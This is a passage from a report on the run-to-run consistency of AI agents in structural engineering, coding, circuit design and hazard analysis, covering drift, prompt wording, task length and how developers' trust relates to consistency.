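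Nine AI models attempted the first two sets, and six attempted the third. The nine also repeated the first set with generic instructions instead of ones written for each type of structure. Each round produced 1,650 results, and there were three rounds, mostly at temperature zero. To pass a job in the first set, the agent's structural model had to match a reference model joint by joint, including the supports and loads, and its calculated forces and movements had to be within 1% of the reference values.

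The overall success rate differed by only 0.85 percentage points between the best round and the worst. Results on individual jobs were much less steady:

| Jobs | Success rate | Passed all three runs | Mixed | Failed all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete request | 82.9% | 67.3% | 26.9% | 5.8% |
| Complete request, generic instructions | 22.0% | 14.0% | 15.3% | 70.7% |
| Faulty request | 82.6% | 72.4% | 19.1% | 8.4% |
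| Image or CAD file | 53.2% | 32.7% | 37.7% | 29.7% |

The average stays steady because jobs that go from pass to fail cancel out jobs that go from fail to pass. If someone tosses 1,650 coins three times, about half the coins change sides between any two rounds, but the share of heads typically differs by only about 2 percentage points between the highest and lowest rounds. With the amount of variation in the table, chance alone would produce a gap of about 1.2 points. The observed gap of 0.85 points therefore reflects the large size of the test and gives almost no evidence of whether the agents were steady.

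Two agents with similar averages can also spread their failures differently. On complete requests, Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 133 of its 150 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 130. Gemini's 17 failures fell on 15 different jobs, while Claude's 20 fell on 11. Despite its lower average, Claude therefore had more jobs that it passed every time (39 of 50, against Gemini's 35), though a difference of four jobs could easily be luck.

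With generic instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 got the same result on all three attempts at each of the 50 jobs, passing 20 and failing 30. Specialised instructions raised its success rate from 40% to 87%, but it passed at least seven jobs on some attempts and failed them on others.

Some of the mixed results may be harmless. The matching rule rejects a model with an extra joint in the middle of a beam, although engineers often add one and it needn't change the answer. An agent that adds the joint in one run but not the next would get a mixed result for two acceptable models. Another problem is that the language model GLM-5.2 judged some of the replies to faulty requests and also came first on that set. This hardly matters for complete requests, because only 9 of the 231 failed runs first went wrong at a check by the judge.

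### Software: ten runs of the same 500 bugs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. They ran each combination of three open models, two agent programs and two temperatures ten times on every bug, for 60,000 attempts in total.

Each agent's success rate on the whole set varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its worst and best runs. The widest spread came at temperature zero, where an agent running the model Devstral-2 fixed between 60.6% and 66.6% of the bugs. At a temperature of 0.2, the range was 61.8% to 65.0%. Ten runs are too few to show that temperature zero made the agent less consistent, but it did not narrow the spread.

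As in the structural study, many more individual tasks changed than the averages suggest:

| Agent | One run succeeds | At least one of five succeeds | All five succeed | Mixed results in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 27.1% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 37.4% |

The agent program, the software around the model, affected results more than rerunning did. At temperature zero, Devstral-2 fixed 64% of bugs when run in a minimal agent program that Bjarnason and colleagues wrote, but only 35% in R2E-Gym, a program with more features. In R2E-Gym, the share of bugs fixed at least once in five attempts was 25 percentage points higher than the share fixed in a single attempt, so the model could evidently fix many bugs there, but only some of the time. A consistency figure therefore applies only to a particular combination of model and agent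 program, and an engineer who changes the program needs to measure consistency again.

Bjarnason and colleagues also found that runs diverge within the first 1% of the trajectory. DeepSWE-preview typically diverged at the 5th token at its normal temperature and at the 56th at temperature zero. In one example, two runs that had to change a class in the web framework Django began with the same 93 tokens. One then continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

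Two runs can't show that the choice of verb caused the failure. Almost every pair of runs diverges early, including pairs that both succeed, so early divergence alone predicts very little. A better test would restart the run many times from just after each version of that sentence and compare the success rates.

With the typical amount of variation in this study, engineers comparing two agents would need to run each agent on the whole set about 9 times to detect a 2-point difference, and 36 times to detect a 1-point difference. A single run of each is usually enough to detect a 10-point difference.

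### Coding sessions with newer models

The models in that study are fairly weak by current standards. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested stronger ones in a more realistic setting in *SWE-Together*. They rebuilt 109 tasks from recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents. A language model played the programmer, adding requests and corrections along the way, and another model scored the final code from 0 to 1. A run succeeded if it scored at least 0.85.

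Seven models did every task twice. The last two columns can be calculated from the published figures. A task with one success in two runs adds half as much to the success rate as a task with two successes, so the share of tasks with mixed results is twice the gap between the first two columns.

| Model | Success rate | Both runs succeed | Mixed | Chance that a success repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
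| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 52% | 22% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 48% | 20% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 46% | 24% | 79% |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 42% | 26% | 76% |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 35% | 34% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 29% | 38% | 60% |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 26% | 28% | 65% |

The more capable models were also more consistent here, but even the best failed to repeat about one in six of its successes. GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 are only 3 points apart in success rate but 7 points apart in how often they succeeded twice, so a buyer comparing only success rates would underestimate the improvement.

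A mixed result doesn't always mean a large difference between the two runs. Wu and colleagues also averaged each task's two scores before applying the pass mark, and Claude Opus 4.6 then passed 58% of tasks instead of 46%. So in about half of its mixed tasks, the failed run was close enough to the pass mark that the average of the two scores passed. The same was true of about a third of Claude Opus 4.8's mixed tasks. The simulated programmer also adds some variation, because it reacts to what the agent does and may send different messages in each run. Real programmers would do the same, but this means the agent doesn't cause all of the difference between runs.

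The scoring can also make agents look more consistent than they are, because an agent will fail some tasks every time, however good its work is. Even the code from the original sessions passes only 78% of the time, partly because some goals, such as explaining a change to the user, can't appear in the code. SWE-bench Verified has a similar fault. Wu and colleagues note that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it after finding that many of the remaining tasks had tests that rejected working solutions or required behaviour the task never specified.

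### Whether the same flaws come back

A program can pass its tests and still contain a dangerous flaw, so engineers may want to know whether flaws recur when a model writes the program again. In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) had three open models write C++ programs for 851 programming-contest tasks, three times each at a temperature of 1. They ran the programs with sanitizers, which detect errors in a running program, such as writing past the end of an array.

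| Source | Lowest share flagged in any round | Highest share flagged in any round |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 8.2% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 9.5% | 10.0% |
| Human programmers (two sets) | 2.2% | 3.0% |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that each model has a stable flaw rate. That conclusion is fair, and it shows that the gap between these models and the human programmers wasn't due to chance in a single round. But they report only overall rates, so their results don't show whether the same tasks produce flawed programs each time. Each round had roughly 700 programs per model that compiled. If the flaws had fallen on a new random selection of tasks in every round, the rates would typically have spanned about 1.8 points. The observed spans were 0.5 to 1.8 points, but this isn't evidence that the flaws moved between tasks, because the spans would also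 be small if the same tasks produced flawed programs every time.

Whether flaws occur at random or recur on the same tasks matters to a programmer who finds one and asks the model to write the program again. If they are random, the new program will probably be clean. Otherwise, it will probably have the same flaw, and the programmer will have to fix the code or change the prompt. The study has three programs for most tasks, so counting how many tasks have zero, one, two or three flagged programs could show which is true.

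The researchers also used ESBMC, a program that searches mathematically for inputs that would make the code fail. Its results varied more between rounds, by up to 7.6 points for Qwen, but they are less reliable because ESBMC reached a verdict on only 40% of the programs. Two runs with the same settings also disagreed on 537 programs, because ESBMC stops after 60 seconds and how far it gets depends on how busy the computer is. Some of the apparent inconsistency in AI-written code can therefore come from the tool that checks it.

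### Circuits: low scores and repeated successes

*ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) has the hardest tasks. An agent can send signals to the pins of a simulated chip and read what comes out, but it can't look inside. It then has six hours to design a circuit that behaves exactly like the chip on every clock cycle. The 18 circuits include processors, an image decoder and a motor controller. Each of six models tried every circuit twice knowing nothing about its purpose, and twice with a description of what the circuit and its pins do.

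Without the description, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed both trials on 27.8% of the circuits and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 33.3%. These figures look like very poor consistency, but they mostly reflect how hard the tasks are. The success rates make it possible to work out what happened on the other circuits:

| Model | Description given? | Passed both trials | Passed one | Passed neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
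| GPT-6 Astra | No | 5 circuits | 2 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 6 | 2 | 10 |

GPT-6 Astra passed 12 of its 36 trials without the description, so it could have passed both trials on at most a third of the circuits. Ten of those 12 passes came in pairs, meaning it passed both trials on five circuits. Both models were close to the split system described earlier, consistently rebuilding some circuits and failing on others, with few in between. The gap between 27.8% and 33.3% is a single circuit, so it's no reason to think either model is more consistent.

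Gou and colleagues also compared partial scores, based on the share of tests that a design passed. Two weaker models, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max, had very similar scores in both trials, but only because their scores were near zero. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the gap between trials grew when they got the description, which also raised their average scores from 3% to 18% and from 5% to 20%, respectively. They probably became less consistent because they sometimes got further. A team that tracks consistency while improving an agent can therefore expect some drops that aren't setbacks.

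A strong model can repeat a small error, as happened with a circuit that handles Ethernet network traffic. All four of GPT-6 Astra's designs scored above 99%, but every one failed two tests of how the circuit responds under ARP, the protocol that devices use to find each other on a local network. Claude Opus 5.5 passed those tests in all four of its trials. More runs of GPT-6 Astra would probably have repeated the error, but comparing one of its designs with one from Claude Opus 5.5 on the right signals would have exposed it.

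Choosing the right signals is difficult. In one of the four runs, GPT-6 Astra did 26 experiments of its own and found no mismatch. The hidden tests showed that its circuit never switched on a signal it should have. Gou and colleagues explain that repeating ordinary traffic increases apparent agreement without testing the cases where a wrong design would behave differently, such as when two kinds of message compete for the same output.

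### Hazard analysis: the same number of hazards, or the same hazards?

Hazard analysis is harder to score because there is rarely a complete list of hazards to compare with. One common method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts with a diagram of what controls what in a system. The analyst then goes through the diagram looking for unsafe control actions, such as a car's computer braking too late or not at all.

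Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that uses a language model to analyse how a system's control actions could go wrong. The model draws up the control diagram, and ordinary software then creates a slot for every way each control action could go wrong. The model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. The researchers tried five models from five vendors on an automatic braking system, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. They then ran every model except OpenAI's twice more, changing the random seed each time.

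The number of unsafe control actions was fairly steady from run to run. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and system, the standard deviation over three runs was at most 12% of the average. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the same number every time. But the average per system ranged from 45 for GPT-4o to 183 for Claude Sonnet 4. An engineer who reran only one model could conclude that the analysis was settled, without learning that another model would list several times as many unsafe control actions.

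A steady count is weak evidence of consistency, because two lists of 100 hazards can have nothing in common. Another experiment by Tetteh and colleagues shows that consistency in the count can differ widely from agreement on content. They had the tool analyse its own design under five versions of its written instructions, three times each. They counted the unsafe control actions and recorded which of 29 safety principles, such as keeping an audit log, appeared in each analysis. They scored agreement on the principles with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

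| Instructions | Standard deviation of the count, as a share of the average | Agreement on which principles appeared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 0.75 |
| General AI principles | 28.1% | 0.66 |
| Rules for hazard analysis | 10.7% | 0.67 |
| Both of the above | 14.6% | 0.82 |
| Both, plus rules for the tool itself | 2.4% | 0.54 |

The version with the fullest instructions gave by far the most consistent number of hazards across runs, but the lowest agreement on their content. Tetteh and colleagues describe this version as the most stable, which is true only of the count. Each version was run three times, so the differences in kappa are uncertain, but they are a good reason to compare the hazards themselves as well as count them.

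That comparison depends heavily on how the tool decides that two hazards match. The tool originally compared labels, so it reported total disagreement whenever two models gave the same controller different names. The current version compares words. When Tetteh and colleagues compared meanings instead, the match rate for most kinds of item rose by 43 to 61 percentage points.

Their paper also openly reports an early finding that did not hold up when the test was repeated. The first trial suggested that the tool identified all eight principles about its own governance only when it had the fullest instructions. When the researchers repeated the test under more controlled conditions, the tool identified six of the eight with no instructions and three with the fullest.

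### How steady are people?

Human analysts disagree too, so a fair judgment of these results needs a human baseline. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, define repeatability as whether different analysts get the same results from the same method on the same system. They suggest measuring it by having several analysts work separately and comparing their results. They didn't do this, and they accept that the results might differ widely. The most likely source of disagreement is the control diagram, because analysts see a system from different perspectives and the rest of the analysis depends on the diagram.

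Tetteh and colleagues had no human baseline either, so their study can't show whether a 12% variation in the number of hazards is better or worse than safety engineers manage.

Rerunning one model is like asking the same analyst to redo the job after forgetting the first attempt. Comparing those reruns with disagreement between different analysts gives the model an unfair advantage, because one analyst will normally agree with herself more than with her colleagues. In the measurement terms from earlier, that would compare the model's repeatability with the humans' reproducibility. It is fairer to compare disagreement between analysts with disagreement between models, such as the gap between GPT-4o's 45 hazards and Claude Sonnet 4's 183.

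The C++ study includes up to two accepted human solutions per task. The sanitizers flagged 2.2% of one set of these solutions and 3.0% of the other. This 0.8-point gap is similar to the change between rounds for the AI models. But these are averages over hundreds of programs by many authors, so they can't show whether two programmers make the same mistake on the same task, or whether one programmer would repeat it.

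### Comparing the fields

The share of tasks with mixed results isn't comparable between these studies, because more runs give each task more chances to produce a different result. A fairer comparison is how often two runs of the same task differ. When three runs of a task give mixed results, one run differs from the other two, so two of the three possible pairs disagree. Multiplying the structural study's mixed share by two-thirds therefore puts it on the same scale as the studies with two runs.

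| Tasks | System | Success rate | Two runs differ | A success repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding sessions | Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 22% | 83% |
| Coding sessions | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 38% | 60% |
| Structures, complete request | Nine models together | 83% | 18% | 89% |
| Structures, image or CAD file | Six set-ups together | 53% | 25% | 76% |
| Circuits, no description | GPT-6 Astra | 33% | 11% | 83% |
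| Circuits, no description | Claude Opus 5.5 | 39% | 11% | 86% |

In every row, systems succeeded more often when repeating a task they had already solved than they did overall, and for the circuits more than twice as often. The two rates would be equal if a system were equally likely to succeed on every task, so one success is evidence that the system will do better than its average on that particular task. The next run still has between a one-in-nine and a two-in-five chance of failing. In all three fields, the systems succeeded reliably on some tasks, rarely or never on others, and inconsistently on the rest.

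These figures shouldn't be applied to other kinds of work. None of the studies covers mechanical design, such as sizing a gearbox, or process engineering, such as designing a chemical plant's heat exchangers and relief valves. Structural analysis is probably the closest field to both, but even its results vary too much between types of task to generalize from. The model Kimi-K2.6 passed all three runs on 80% of the faulty structural requests, 58% of the complete ones and none of the jobs that started from an image or CAD file.

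The circuit study, which tested the most recent models, also ran only two trials per setting, while the beam study ran each problem 500 times on a model from 2024. At the 95% confidence level used earlier, a model that passes both of its two trials could still have a true success rate as low as 22%.

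## Whether measured consistency holds after the test

A repeated-run test measures a system on particular days, with particular prompts, files and tools, but engineers then use the system for months. In that time, the provider may change the model, a colleague may reword the prompt, and somebody may connect the system to a new drawing archive or ask it to size a whole floor instead of one beam. Any of these changes can make the test result outdated. However, some apparent changes over time are ordinary variation between runs.

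### A day later

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, used a model as a judge to rank ten candidate solutions to an arithmetic problem. Before relying on it, they sent it 100 requests, waited a day and sent the same requests again. They had decided in advance that at least 99 of the rankings had to match, but only 78 did. They called this overnight drift.

They then tested that explanation in a preregistered study, fixing the design and the rules for interpreting the results beforehand. They sent the same 100 requests in ten rounds over two days, with five rounds a day at least two hours apart, and compared every pair of rounds.

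| Rounds compared | Number of comparisons | Whole ranking matches (median) | Top choice matches (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 20 | 80.5% | 95% |
| Different days | 25 | 80.0% | 96% |

Outputs already varied within an afternoon, and waiting overnight added no measurable instability. The original 78% agreement was well inside the same-day range of 73% to 83%. A second study over five more days gave 81.5% and 81.0%. Models from four providers also showed essentially no difference between days, although their same-day agreement ranged from 74% to 88%.

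Matching the whole ranking is a strict criterion, because even swapping two adjacent items out of ten counts as a mismatch. Half of the 22 changed rankings in the first replay differed by only one such swap. Even so, anyone who replays a test after a month and finds that a fifth of the results changed will probably attribute the change to drift, unless they know how many change within a day.

Seven days of results can't show that a system will stay the same for a year. Same-day agreement also varied in the five-day study, from 78% on the worst day to 82.5% on the best two, and nothing Zhu and Zhang recorded would have identified the worst day in advance.

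*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) instead gave 16 models about 105 small pass-or-fail tests, such as decoding a word or reading a transit map, without repeating them on the same day. Most models took the tests once a day from 17 to 31 August 2026, and the more expensive ones took them less often. Scores went up and down, models swapped places in the ranking, and no model showed a steady trend. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that models may both improve and degrade after release.

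The daily scores can't show whether the models themselves changed, because a model that attempts each test once a day will get a different score each day even if it stays the same. The top two models averaged 73% and 72%. If their runs vary about as much as those in the coding study by Zhou, Wen and colleagues, chance moves each daily score by about 2 points, and the second model will beat the first more than a third of the time. The two DeepSeek models, whose scores moved most, took only the 35 or so text tests, so chance would affect their scores more. Running the whole set twice on the same day would show how much of the movement is due to chance.

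### After an update

Models do sometimes change after release. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. On 29 July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had changed GPT-5.6 Sol after releasing it. A trial of GardenBench in the days before had suggested that the model was getting worse, but the evidence was weak because the trial made only one attempt per test.

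Choosing a dated model version helps keep behaviour consistent after the test, but doesn't guarantee it. Zhu and Zhang point out that in its documentation, Anthropic promises fixed weights for a given model name but warns that server changes can still cause minor differences in behaviour.

The fingerprint that some providers return with each answer, described earlier, does not reliably show whether a model's behaviour has changed. OpenAI's fingerprint took 19 different values during one day of the study. Rankings with the same fingerprint matched 85% of the time, and rankings with different fingerprints matched 88% of the time. DeepSeek's fingerprint never changed, yet only 88% of its rankings matched. Two other providers returned no fingerprint. Engineers therefore have to run the test again to find out whether behaviour has changed.

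### Different wording

People rarely send exactly the prompt that somebody tested. In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) gave nine open models, now obsolete, the same questions with ten different prompts. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice set with up to ten options per question, the gap between a model's scores with its best and worst prompts ranged from 1.3 to 15.2 percentage points.

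Changing the order of the options mattered about as much. Llama 3.1 405B beat the 70B model by 1 point with one order and by 12 points with another, so a buyer could have concluded either that the larger model was hardly worth having or that it was far better.

Those ranges leave out one of the ten prompts, which told the model to reply with only a single letter. It lowered every model's score so much that Nalbandyan and colleagues excluded it to avoid exaggerating the variation. Scores probably fell because the model had no room to work through the problem. This prompt matters more to engineers than the other nine because they often restrict the model to a bare answer after testing it. They try out the beam job in a chat window, where the model shows its working, and then connect the model to a spreadsheet that accepts only "IPE 270".

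Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, offer a statistical test for whether an agent stays consistent when the task changes but its meaning doesn't. For rewording, it works like this:

1. Write several versions of each task, by paraphrasing it, translating it into another language and back, or adding irrelevant text.
2. Run the agent on the original and on every version, and mark each run pass or fail.
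3. For each task, compare every pair of runs. A pair scores 1 if both passed or both failed, and 0 otherwise. The average is the task's agreement score.
4. Average the scores of all the tasks. Divide the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of tasks to get the standard error.
5. Subtract 1, which is perfect agreement, from the average, and divide the result by the standard error. If the answer is below about −1.64, conclude that the agent is inconsistent.

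For example, if three runs of the beam job pass and one fails, three of the six pairs agree, so the task scores 0.5.

The last step is the weak point, because a significant result doesn't show that the inconsistency is large enough to matter. If the agent agrees perfectly on 97 tasks out of 100 and scores 0.5 on the other three, its average is 0.985, which most engineers would be very happy with. But the test statistic is −1.75, so the test rejects consistency. Three such tasks would lead to the same rejection even in a set of 10,000. A single disagreement is already enough to disprove perfect agreement without any statistics.

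The engineer can easily fix this by subtracting the level of agreement that the job requires, rather than 1, from the average, and checking that the average is reliably above that level. If 100 tasks have an average agreement of 0.92 with a standard error of 0.02, and the job requires 0.90, the statistic is (0.92 − 0.90)/0.02 = 1, which is below the 1.64 needed to conclude that the agent meets the requirement.

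Raj and colleagues tested two agents, one running GPT-5-mini and the other Kimi-K2, on bug fixing, data transformation and function calls. Agreement under rewording was mostly between 0.75 and 0.90. Some of the disagreement would have appeared even with identical prompts, so these figures overstate the effect of wording. They are compatible with the Princeton group's finding that paraphrasing hurt some agents badly and others not at all.

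A second test, for trajectories, deals with this problem. The engineer runs the original prompt several times and the changed prompt several times, and measures how similar the runs are on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is

average similarity among original runs + average similarity among changed runs − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

Suppose the similarity within each group is 0.7. If the similarity between the groups is also 0.7, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 − 1.4 = 0, and the rewording made no difference, however erratic the agent is. If it is only 0.5, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 − 1.0 = 0.4. The same method works for any change, and Zhu and Zhang used a simple form of it when they compared agreement within a day with agreement across days.

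### Different files, tools and servers

Changes to an agent's surroundings can lower its success rate far more than rewording the prompt. In one experiment by Raj and colleagues, the agent had to fetch a software bug's description from a simulated issue tracker instead of reading it in the prompt. The Kimi-K2 agent's success rate fell to 25%, though with a wide margin of error. In another, the agent had to write function calls in XML instead of the more common JSON data format. The same agent's success rate was 0.1% because it kept writing XML with mismatched tags and missing brackets, a problem that repeating the JSON version could not have revealed.

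The size of a change doesn't reliably predict its effect. When Raj and colleagues added unused code to the files, large amounts did no more harm than small ones. But switching the data format, which a programmer might do in one line, stopped the agent from working. Details that people don't usually consider part of the task, such as the operating system in Microsoft's experiment, can also matter.

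Server load can also affect consistency. Zhu and Zhang ran an open model on their own machine, using batch-invariant routines, which are supposed to make outputs repeatable. When the server was quiet, about 1.3% of the valid rankings differed between rounds. With eight other streams of requests running, 10.8% differed, about as many as on some of the commercial services. An engineer who tests a private server when it is quiet should therefore test it again when it is busy. This was one model on one software set-up, so the result doesn't show that batch-invariant routines fail in general.

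### Longer tasks

Suppose an agent is 99% accurate at sizing a beam and has to size all 20 beams in a floor. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. This is how quickly small error rates add up:

| Steps | 99% success per step | 99.9% success per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |

Real steps aren't independent. If the agent misreads the floor load and uses the wrong value throughout, all 20 beams are wrong together. If its mistakes always coincided like this, the whole floor would be right 99% of the time. If they never coincided, each beam would spoil a different 1% of floors, and the whole floor would be right 80% of the time. The true figure must be between these two, so the 82% estimate, which assumes independence, is close to the worst case.

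That worst case assumes that every step succeeds 99% of the time, which a test on single beams can't guarantee. Later steps may be harder because the agent has more earlier work to keep track of. If the last ten beams each succeed only 95% of the time, the estimate for the floor, assuming independent errors, falls to 54%. But an agent that checks its work may find and repair a mistake, so a failed step doesn't always ruin the job.

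In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) gave ten open models 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, and ran each task three times at a temperature of 0.7. They also scored partial progress from 0 to 1. The table shows the results averaged over all ten models.

| Time a person would need | Success rate, all tasks | Partial score, software | Partial score, documents |
|---|---|---|---|
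| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Over 2 hours | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.71 |

Performance on software tasks fell by half, while performance on document tasks hardly changed. One reason is that the time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how much an agent has to do. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls.

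Despite the paper's title, its tables give the success rate of single runs, not how often all three runs succeeded. DeepSeek V3 succeeded in 80% of its runs on the longest tasks. It could have passed all three runs on as few as 39% of those tasks, if its failures were spread across as many tasks as possible, or as many as 80%, if they all fell on the same tasks.

Khanal and colleagues conclude that success rates fall faster with task length than they would if steps failed independently. Their own figures mostly don't support this. They treat a long task as about four short ones. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model succeeded on 74% of short tasks, so its predicted rate on long ones was 0.74⁴, or 30%, but its actual rate was 63%. Eight of the ten models matched or beat their predicted rates. The comparison is rough because the long tasks were different jobs, not four short ones in a row.

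Their theory also has a mistake. If the failure rate per step is fixed, clustered failures make an agent more likely to get through every step, as the 20 beams show, but in their formula clustering makes this less likely.

A better explanation for the decline is that the long tasks were harder from the start. One model, GLM-4.5 Air, failed before finishing the first subtask in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% on the longest ones. An agent that fails this early has had little time to accumulate errors, though Khanal and colleagues take these failures as a sign that errors build on each other.

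A tool's effect can also change on longer tasks. Giving the agents a notepad slightly helped two models on the shorter tasks but none of the ten on the longer ones, where it cut Kimi K2.5's partial score from 0.85 to 0.71.

### What a time horizon measures

The best-known figures on task length come from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, which evaluates AI models. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it should complete half the time. It measures task difficulty, not how long the agent can work unattended. An engineer who gives an agent a job as long as its 50% horizon should expect it to fail about half the time. In May 2026, METR also warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that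 the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

A 50% horizon also doesn't show whether a system succeeds about half the time on each task or always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on others. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reported that on tasks close to that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

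Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph based on 50% success doesn't address reliability at all. That describes the graph fairly, but METR also publishes 80% horizons, which have grown at a similar pace. The length of tasks that AI can complete dependably has therefore also been rising quickly, from a much lower level.

How much lower depends on the success rate the job needs. Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. Its odds of success rose from even to 4 to 1 when the task was a quarter as long. If that pattern continued, a 99% success rate would need a task of about 10 minutes, though this is only an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

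Live work is often harder than test tasks of the same stated length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026, agents working inside the company completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The kind of work mattered at least as much as the length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

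Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from company data that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. These figures differ from METR's partly because of how task length is measured. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that they may need up to ten times as long as someone who knows it well. Even so, the success rate on clean test tasks poorly predicts success on messier work.

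### When to test again

The clearest reason to repeat a test is a known change to the model, the agent software, the prompt template, the tools or the output format. If the old version is still available, the engineer should run both versions several times on the same day and compare how much the outputs differ between versions with how much they differ between runs of the same version.

Other changes happen without notice, so engineers also need to test on a schedule. One of Zhu and Zhang's 100-request replays cost 0.30 yuan, or about 4 US cents, though long agent tasks cost far more. Engineers can use the normal range of agreement to decide when to investigate. In Zhu and Zhang's study, two rounds on the same day matched on 73 to 83 requests out of 100, so fewer than 70 matches would be a good reason to investigate. That threshold would nearly always catch a fall in typical agreement from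 80% to 60%, but it would usually miss a fall to 77%. Outputs also stop matching when a system improves, so some of the requests should have known answers to show whether the system got better or worse.

How often to test depends on how much work the engineer is willing to redo. A team that does 200 calculations a day and tests once a week could produce 1,000 with a changed system before anyone notices.

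Live work can also move away from the tested tasks while the system stays the same. Engineers can catch this by listing what the test covered and comparing new requests with that list. For example, a test might cover single beams with spans from 3 to 9 metres, evenly spread loads and prompts written by the structural team. A 12-metre span, a floor with 20 beams or a prompt pasted from a client's email would fall outside it. Repeating the old tasks won't measure consistency on these requests, so the engineer has to add new tasks to the test.

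## How measured consistency should change what engineers delegate

Developers deciding how far to trust an AI coding assistant mostly go by whether its code works. Consistency seems to matter much less to them. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 71 computer science students before a lecture on GitHub Copilot, straight after it, and after a ten-day project in which they used Copilot to add a feature to a large program. The students rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

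| Statement | Before lecture | After lecture | After project |
|---|---|---|---|
| I know what Copilot will do next time | 2.59 | 3.58 | 3.83 |
| I trust Copilot's output | 3.18 | 3.06 | 3.31 |
| Overall, I trust Copilot | 2.96 | 3.08 | 3.15 |

The students felt much better able to predict Copilot, but their trust in it hardly changed. Of the twelve students who lost trust during the lecture, nine blamed incorrect code and only two blamed Copilot's variability, although the lecturer had just explained that its outputs vary. After the project, incorrect code was again one of the main reasons for losing trust, and variability was no longer a common one. The survey had no control group, and the statement about predicting Copilot measures how well students thought they understood it, not whether it gave them the same answer twice. The survey therefore shows only that these students rarely mentioned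 consistency, not that consistency has no effect on trust.

Respondents to other surveys also put correctness first. Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, asked 57 people at one technology company what they valued in an assistant, and correctness ranked highest in every division. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), 41 participants said they trusted Gemini's suggestions because they could check them against their own knowledge or other sources, and 26 said suggestions that didn't work had made them mistrustful.

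Developers who use AI agents more also tend to trust them more, with a correlation of 0.58 in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026). Experience may build trust, or people who already trust agents may use them more. Trust also varied with familiarity among the 179 students in *Engineering Students' Usage and Perceptions of GitHub Copilot in Open-Source Projects* (2026). That study's questionnaire asked whether Copilot responds the same way under the same conditions, but the analysis combines the answers into a broader reliability score.

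V, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, compared their five grounds for trust with the concerns in two earlier papers on AI software engineers. Neither paper had a direct equivalent of what they call stability, which means behaving consistently across similar prompts and conditions. They suggest that consistency gets less attention than correctness or transparency. Two papers are limited evidence for that, but the surveys of developers fit this view.

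### What people say and what they do

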